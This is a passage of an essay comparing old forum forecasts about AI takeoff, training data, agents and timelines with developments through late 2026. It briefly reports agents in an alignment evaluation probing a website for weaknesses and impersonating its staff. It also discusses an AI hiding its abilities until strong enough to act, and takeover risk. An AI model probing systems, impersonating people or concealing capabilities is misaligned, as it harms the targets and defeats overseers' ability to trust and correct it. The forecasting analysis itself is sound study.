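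Yudkowsky had guessed that AI would need about ten large insights, while Hanson had expected many small improvements. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as the product of a hundred little things. But in the research Ho describes, the Transformer and the discovery that labs had been training too-large networks on too little text account for most of the measured gain. Reasoning models may be a third large insight. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. So 1a3orn's verdict looks weaker than it did in 2023.

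This doesn't support the idea of a small team in a basement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago group that reviewed earlier research and ran some small tests. The group found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Yudkowsky has suggested that researchers used so much compute because of their own limitations, and that cleverer people could have managed with less. Nobody can rule that out, but his 2008 forecast was about human researchers.

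Running a finished model takes much less compute than training one, and a reader thought this counted slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, since good models could already run on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that those models were much weaker than the best ones and couldn't keep learning. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had since fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies. Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, possibly because its developer can briefly charge extra.

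Small models trained on a larger model's output can also fall well short of it. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's output, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on one set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, according to Epoch AI. On the same PhD-level science test, it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72%. Guessing would give 25%, because each question has four possible answers.

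### Human data

1a3orn found it harder to decide whether AI needs what people already know. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's view, since it learned Go without studying human games. But DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and much more complicated play, needed human examples to get started, and GPT-4, then the most broadly capable AI, had learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn also noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. One reader would have judged Hanson the clear winner on this question, because the most useful systems mostly imitated human experts and rarely produced new knowledge.

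That description of them is now out of date. Developers still begin by training a model on text, but they then give it many practice tasks and reward it for succeeding. In a programming task, for example, the model writes code, and an automatic test checks whether it works. The model can find solutions that nobody has shown it, as AlphaGo Zero did. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused so much on this later stage that it trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. AI also has a growing role in published mathematics, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

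All this has strengthened Yudkowsky's case, but people still do much of the work. They design the practice tasks, choose the texts and write examples for the models to learn from. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI. If Ho is right that better data explains much of the gain in efficiency, training data has mattered even more than 1a3orn thought. Hanson still seems slightly ahead, because the leading labs still use human examples for language, whereas DeepMind discarded them for Go.

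### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

A year before 1a3orn's review, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people gave Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight, given his record. At each stage of his career, Garfinkel wrote, Yudkowsky had been guided by a dramatic, confident belief about technology that later proved wrong or at least looked overconfident. As a young man, he had thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. He had published a design for general intelligence, but nobody had built anything significant on it. He had also believed that a small team with the computers of the 2000s might find a few deep insights and take over the world. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples, and later wrote that he should have explained how he chose them.

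Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, disagreed with much of this. Gwern said Yudkowsky had never claimed that neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous if they did. Gwern was amazed that anyone could think the past decade favoured Hanson. Researchers were running very simple programs on vastly more compute and getting systems that came to dominate whole fields and steadily became more like agents. Gwern thought this was close to what Yudkowsky had expected, while Hanson had wanted experts to build a separate small model for each problem.

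Garfinkel accepted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had expected too many separate modules, but thought Hanson's general emphasis on compute and data was closer to the truth. In his summary, Gwern also credits Yudkowsky with more than Yudkowsky wrote at the time. 1a3orn searched the debate for a prediction that simple designs would work across many fields, and found only a prediction that human-level AI would be broad. A need for vastly more compute is also the opposite of what Yudkowsky predicted in 2008.

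They also disagreed about how much credit Yudkowsky should get for persuading people. Gwern argued that the organisations studying AI safety would not exist without him. Garfinkel answered by imagining a forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but that wouldn't show the 50% estimate had been reasonable. Another reader of Garfinkel's post thought that anyone who makes large claims in a new field will end up with a mixed record, and that people with clean records have usually made no such claims.

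In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said he had not believed that "stacking more layers of transformers" would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was already beyond where he had expected the approach to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

Gwern saw this as a mistake about one generation of neural networks, since Yudkowsky had always thought that some kind might work eventually. A longtime supporter of neural networks was less forgiving and complained of "groupthink" on LessWrong. He wrote that saying Yudkowsky had merely thought other approaches safer was a weak defense if none of them had ever had a chance of working.

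### Tool or agent

People on the forums also disagreed about what kind of system the first capable AI would be. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He thought the Institute had overlooked "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps. Google Maps displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, would choose a course of action and carry it out itself. Karnofsky pointed out that almost all existing software worked as a tool.

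Yudkowsky replied that an AI clever enough to plan for people would still need to know which outcomes they wanted, so building a tool would not avoid the hardest problem. Gwern later argued that customers would pay more for an AI that acts on its own, because having a person approve every step slows the system down, and that acting would also help it learn. Karnofsky eventually gave up the idea that developers could stop at tools.

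Karnofsky was right that tools would come first. The early versions of ChatGPT answered questions and left the user to act on the answers, and in 2023 1a3orn still didn't think AI systems were enough like agents to exchange knowledge by themselves. But Gwern was right that customers would then want agents. By 2026, companies were using them to write software and do other long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold. Stewart reported an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, although this was an upper limit and assumed that they would run on cheap models.

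### Connected to the internet

Members of SL4 and LessWrong often discussed keeping a new AI on a computer with no outside connection until its developers had good reason to trust it. They argued mostly about whether this would be enough. Few said how likely developers were to do it, but the discussion made most sense if careful developers would at least try.

The leading companies did not normally keep their AI systems off the internet. They trained language models on text from the web and sold access to them online, then gave agents web browsers so that they could do more for customers. A company can hardly sell a model that outsiders cannot reach. Some labs hold back their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers, which limits who can use the models but doesn't cut them off from the internet. In Yudkowsky's stories from 2008, an AI rents computers and emails a laboratory.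 He was right to assume that it would be online.

Even safety tests have taken place on the open internet. In October 2026, AI agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's public website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

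## How fast AI has advanced compared with the takeoff forecasts

Takeoff involves at least three questions, which people on the forums often argued about as if they were one. The first is whether AI would improve smoothly or in leaps on its way to human level. The second is whether one project would pull away from the others. The third is how much progress would speed up once AI systems did AI research themselves. A forecaster could be right about one question and badly wrong about another. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about the first two, but only early evidence about the third.

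### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours in online chats looking for a disagreement that events could settle within a few years. They found this surprisingly hard because, as Astral Codex Ten explained, Christiano expected everything to grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky expected the same until everyone suddenly died. Yudkowsky listed some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but neither was going to happen soon enough to be useful.

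Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the world's best school mathematicians try to solve six problems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano started below 4%, but raised his figure to 8% after he went through ten past contests and found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered.

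Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest had to reach the gold-medal standard within contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. A silver or bronze medal would not count, though Christiano thought one of those much more likely. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, below 4%.

Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Math Olympiad (IMO), according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, but this was not enough for gold. On 19 July 2025, a reader of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reported that OpenAI had announced a gold-medal score. Google also announced one. Yudkowsky had once said "by the end of 2025", which caused some confusion about the deadline. Christiano explained on the page for the prediction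 market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that his own forecast was about an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. He was right about the sixth problem, which both companies' systems failed to solve.

The win is only weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. He gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that reader should have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Someone who initially favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. Ten independent wins of this size would be needed to produce odds of about a thousand to one, and the two could find only one question to disagree on.

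Christiano suggested that readers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky, but withdrew the suggestion after someone objected that neither man had spent much time on the subject. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, and a commenter who guessed 30% did better than either.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would multiply his odds by about 2.3, slightly more than the forecast itself required. But he thought theorem proving was a poor test of his main argument. He expected smooth progress where many people were competing to improve something valuable, and in 2021 few people worked on theorem provers.

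### Steady trends and sudden jumps

After the IMO result, a LessWrong member argued in *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* that it should have surprised nobody. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that it can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, had a time horizon of 20 minutes at 80% reliability. The writer assumed that labs keep a model for about six months before releasing it, so he counted nine months of progress. At the pace he expected in mathematics, the time horizon would double three times in that period, to 160 minutes, which is longer than the average of 90 minutes that contestants get for each problem.

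One reader was suspicious of the words "was predictable" because the writer had chosen the trend, the reliability and the doubling time after the answer was known. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2021. He expected that after a surprising event, even the end of the world, somebody would always find a smooth trend that fit it.

Astral Codex Ten used an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year to illustrate the problem. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. Gwern had the same objection to relying on steady text-prediction scores. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast other things, such as the jobs AI would do and how much people would pay for it. He wanted Yudkowsky to name a measure that would jump.

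The measures since then partly support both men, because progress has sped up a lot but hasn't jumped from useless to superhuman. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

The best candidate for a leap in 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated its time horizon at 87 hours at 50% reliability, compared with about 12 for the earlier Opus 4.6. If the title is right, the model was about six months ahead of the trend. That is far less than the 7,000 years AI Impacts calculated for the first atomic bombs, but six months is a long time in a field that moves this quickly.

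In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested several ordinary explanations for the jump. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on a broad index of capabilities and might only have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months. Todd also considered whether AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster, but doubted it at the time.

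Scores on individual tests jumped much more. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. On this test, AI went from almost nothing to roughly human performance in eight months. But steady improvement can look like a jump on any test scored from 0% to 100%, because models score almost nothing until they can handle puzzles of that difficulty, and soon afterwards they can solve nearly all of them.

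Christiano's forecast was closer to the overall path. As he expected, AI systems were somewhat useful for several years before they became very useful, and investors put in enormous sums along the way. Yudkowsky was right that smooth curves are little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. This matters for safety because someone worried about AI designing weapons needs to know when it will be able to do so.

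### How far ahead the leaders are

No company had a lasting lead in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis placed behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open models came from China, where companies had narrowed the gap partly by training on American models' output.

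Hanson and Christiano expected the leading AI projects to stay close together. Yudkowsky expected one project to end up far ahead, but only after AI began to improve itself rapidly, so a close race before that point doesn't contradict his forecast.

Public rankings may also understate the gap. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who said that the labs have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and run their own AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer uses.

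A short lead could become a long one if research speeds up. Suppose a lab is three months ahead when AI makes its progress ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. Yudkowsky made this argument with more extreme numbers, about a project with a seven-day lead.

Theft might keep the race close even then. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, Christiano said the labs' security was too weak to protect a very powerful system or the methods for building it. He thought China could steal a superintelligence while an American lab was still developing it. Hanson had listed leaks among the things that keep rivals level, though he was thinking of firms that make lawnmowers and mobile phones.

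### AI systems doing AI research

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the research tasks its agents complete without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still considered people central to the work.

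These figures measure activity, and a lab can be much busier without making much more progress. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But it expected overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

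METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure AI progress directly. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), they found that the company's scores on a broad capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

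The evidence has serious gaps. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. If Anthropic is speeding up more than everyone else, that would be an early sign of one project pulling ahead of the others. METR suggested more ordinary explanations, such as earlier Anthropic scores that were too low. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

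Even a doubling would mean that AI had made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra allowed for two to three times.
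2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, algorithms improve with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much of it.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough estimate was ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits well, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it made them faster. METR began a new experiment to see whether this had changed but could not complete it, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

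Kwa (2026) instead estimated the gain in researchers' output from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Staff there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

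People often quote these numbers as if they all measured the same thing:

| What sped up at Anthropic | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Kwa |
| Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | more than 2 times | Kwa |
| Researchers' labour, from all uses of AI | about 10 times | Cotra |
| Improvement of algorithms | 2 to 3 times | Cotra |
| Overall progress | 1.9 times | Bot Mutiny |

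Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That was five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, their own scenario of an intelligence explosion. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI.

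A single doubling of speed can't settle the old argument about recursive self-improvement, because it fits both a feedback loop that soon levels off and one that keeps accelerating. Cotra found that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also shows how progress could stall, because AI has to make researchers faster and faster just to keep progress at double the old pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

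### World output

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so neither doubling has happened and the question is still open. In early 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's view a 69% chance of being right.

Yudkowsky never expected AI's economic effects to give much warning. He thought regulators would delay useful products for years, and that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. He also thought a capable AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Slow economic growth therefore can't count against his view, which makes the view harder to refute but less informative.

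Christiano's forecast could still fail this test. If superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output doubles during 2028, the first one-year doubling will start before any four-year doubling is complete, unless growth rises far above 3% very soon. The takeoff would then be fast by his definition, even if each version of AI was only slightly better than the last.

### What the participants say now

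Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as people do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

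In the interview with Patel a few days later, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the labs do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. He put the three-year risk close to 50% if the labs take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He wants the labs to stop working on better algorithms "right now", according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

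Much of this fits what Christiano wrote in 2018, though it sounds like a conversion to Yudkowsky's side. He already gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance then, and his "slow" takeoff was always drastic by ordinary standards. The date he expects has changed the most. Patel also asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, which was awkward because Christiano had offered to judge AI by what people pay for it.

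Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had supported his views better than Hanson's. He has since campaigned for an international ban on building superintelligence. Years of steady improvement do little to reassure someone who expected it to continue until the end. Hanson continued to reject FOOM after ChatGPT appeared. The standard he had set after AlphaGo Zero was a single system outperforming the rest of the world across the whole economy, and no system has come close.

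### Forecasts that have failed and forecasts still open

Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came more than six years after GPT-3, and no AI has started building such a ring.

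The forecast that has failed most clearly is that AI would pass through the human range of ability too quickly for people to live with it at that level. In 2008 Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to push an AI steadily past the most intelligent people without setting off an intelligence explosion. They have done roughly that in mathematics, where AI narrowly missed a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2024, won one in 2025 and solved famous open problems in 2026. He also thought very uneven abilities would be strange, but OpenAI's agents are good at one part of a researcher's job and poor at another. He could fairly answer that he was writing about general intelligence, which these systems don't fully have yet.

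Forecasters who expected gradual progress have made mistakes too, mostly by expecting too little. Christiano was too doubtful about the Olympiad, and Greenblatt and *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. These errors are smaller than predicting that something would take hours when it takes years.

Nobody has yet tested the central claim about FOOM, that an AI able to do all of AI research would leave everyone else behind within weeks. Researchers can watch for this using METR's measurement. If Anthropic is still improving at about twice its old speed in late 2027, with far better AI doing the research, the difficulty of finding new ideas will have offset most of the gain, much as Hanson would expect. If it is improving at ten times its old speed and still accelerating, the feedback loop Yudkowsky described is happening, and it will matter a great deal whether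 it is happening at other labs too.

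## When human-level AI was expected

People who argued about takeoff usually had a date in mind for its starting point, the arrival of roughly human-level AI. From 2007 on, forum members and researchers who knew them collected these dates in polls. Most groups thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050. LessWrong's readers gave later dates, around 2070 or 2080.

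### The polls and the people who answered them

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024) lists 20 polls. The table shows the LessWrong surveys, which are the closest to the forums, and two larger polls of researchers for comparison. Each year in the table is the median answer.

| Poll | Answers | What respondents had to date | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
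| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| LessWrong, 2009 | under 200 | The singularity | – | 2067 | – |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 | AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| LessWrong, 2011 | up to 1,090 | The singularity | – | 2080 | – |
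| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 | AI is roughly as good as people, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| LessWrong, 2016 | 1,233 | The singularity, assuming it happens | – | 2080 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |

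Most of the people surveyed already took the subject seriously. Bruce Klein, a futurist then connected with the Singularity Institute, ran his poll online, and AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends". AGI-09 was a conference for researchers trying to build general AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, handed out its questionnaire at its own conference on machine intelligence, and about 41% of those present returned it. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

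Alexander Kruel wrote to experts on LessWrong's behalf. In the letter reprinted in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he told them he was not a journalist and wanted an informal interview for a community blog. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people, but only 20 gave all three dates.

Different audiences gave very different answers. In 2006, 123 people at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Three years later, the median attendee at the AGI-09 conference gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. Researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and attend conferences about it, so polls at those conferences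 skew toward early dates.

In the oldest poll, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when they expected human-level AI. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022, and fewer than a third expected it within twenty. These answers contradict the common story that the field's pioneers all promised human-level AI within a few years.

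Hanson tried to avoid guesses about the future. Over several years, he asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. Nearly all of those whose field was still below human level said less than 10% of the way. At 10% every twenty years, reaching human level would take two centuries. This estimate relied purely on the outside view, projecting past progress forward, and it now looks like the worst of the forecasts because progress has since been much faster.

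### What a median year means

Alexander's 2011 survey asked LessWrong readers for the year that the singularity was equally likely to come before or after. Some pointed out in the comments that the question could be read two ways. A respondent could assume that the singularity will happen and choose the year on that basis, or could count the chance that it never happens as part of "after".

Suppose someone thinks that a singularity, if it comes at all, is equally likely in any year between 2011 and 2111. On the conditional reading, which assumes that it will come, the answer is 2061, however doubtful the person is. On the other reading, the answer is the year by which a singularity is 50% likely to have happened, so it depends on that doubt. Someone who is 80% sure it will come should write 2073, and someone who is 60% sure should write 2094. Someone who is 49% sure has no correct year to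 write, because the probability never reaches 50%. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore give answers decades apart, and a sceptic might leave the question blank and not be counted in the median.

Later surveys stated the condition. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* gives a median of 2080, the same as in 2011. If many people in 2011 had used the reading that gives later dates, the new wording should have made the median earlier. Perhaps few had, or perhaps expected dates moved later between the surveys and cancelled the effect. The published medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

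The mean answers were useless. In 2009 the mean was the year 9899, because one person had answered 100,000, and in 2016 it was about 81 quadrillion. Some readers suspected that an earlier question in the 2011 survey, which mentioned 2100, had biased answers towards that year. Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference, and 2100 was still the most common answer in 2016, probably because people like round numbers.

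Professional researchers were no more consistent. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2106 or later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone can't come after the first. This gap of at least 45 years is larger than most of the differences between the polls in the table, so it is unwise to read much into a ten-year difference between groups.

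Even "passing the Turing test" was unclear. Some people at AGI-09 asked which version of the test the organisers meant. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that they were encouraged to think of an hour-long conversation, because a simple chatbot might pass a five-minute test.

### Early dates that failed

In about 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that a few years earlier he would have predicted the singularity between 2005 and 2020. His real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and he had widened the range until a date outside it seemed unlikely. He now preferred to talk about a target date, 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if somebody gave him $100 million a year. The Singularity Institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

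Yudkowsky never received the money his 2005 target depended on, so that target was never properly tested. His forecast range failed, even though he had doubled its width to be safe. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or before as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". That advice is useful to someone who wants to know what he thinks now, but a grader still has to count the forecast, since otherwise anyone could improve their record by disowning their misses.

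In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He was wrong about superintelligence, since GPT-4, released in 2023, was superhuman at very little apart from speed and breadth of knowledge. But his date was a rather good guess at when machines would start to do a wide range of intellectual work, and he made it when most of the field had stopped discussing the subject.

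Legg's most likely year, 2025, has also passed, but he gave a probability distribution, and most of it falls in later years. He told TIME that he had first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 more than two decades earlier. His forecast of an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 is easier to check. LessWrong readers later nominated Gato as a match. Gato was a 2022 DeepMind network that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was more than two years late and couldn't process sound, which Legg had included in his description. One reader thought that a determined team could have built a qualifying system in 2019, but that nobody had been trying very hard.

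### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this claim against 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "between 2030 and 2045" became 2037. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that. If the forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he kept the date, because the database had about as many predictions of weaker kinds as of stronger ones. For phrases such as "during this century", he chose a year based on the surrounding text.

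Predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. LessWrong's 2011 survey also fits this finding, since one reader calculated that the median respondent, aged 25, could expect to die about 19 years before the median predicted date for the singularity.

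The evidence gave more support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of these placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the other 33 predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The two concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and people quoted this widely for the next few years.

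That conclusion came from a mistake in a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others, depending on whether they had explained their reasoning. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

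Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters actually did:

| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the other groups did. The samples are small, and they can't show whether these researchers knew more or had chosen the field because they were optimists. Events since then have fit their forecasts better than those of the half of "everyone else" who expected to wait more than 75 years.

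Even after the correction, forecasts still favored dates about twenty years away, at least among people who worked on AI or wrote about the future. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested an innocent explanation: when people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years feels too soon without a clear plan for building it, and more than fifty feels overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. Judging by eye, he thought the typical forecast date had moved about a year later every year. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists and Kruel's interviewees. Many of these forecasters also knew Kurzweil's and Moravec's hardware charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

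A forecast of human-level AI can come true even if it was made out of habit. In 2008, "twenty years" meant 2028, which many people in the field now consider plausible, but anyone who said it then would probably have said "twenty years" in 1988 too.

Armstrong and Sotala better explained why human-level AI was hard to predict. They argued that people can estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but not when someone will have a necessary insight. For example, they doubted that anyone could say when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, though they thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent. Claude found a proof fourteen years later.

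### Milestones that were supposed to come just before

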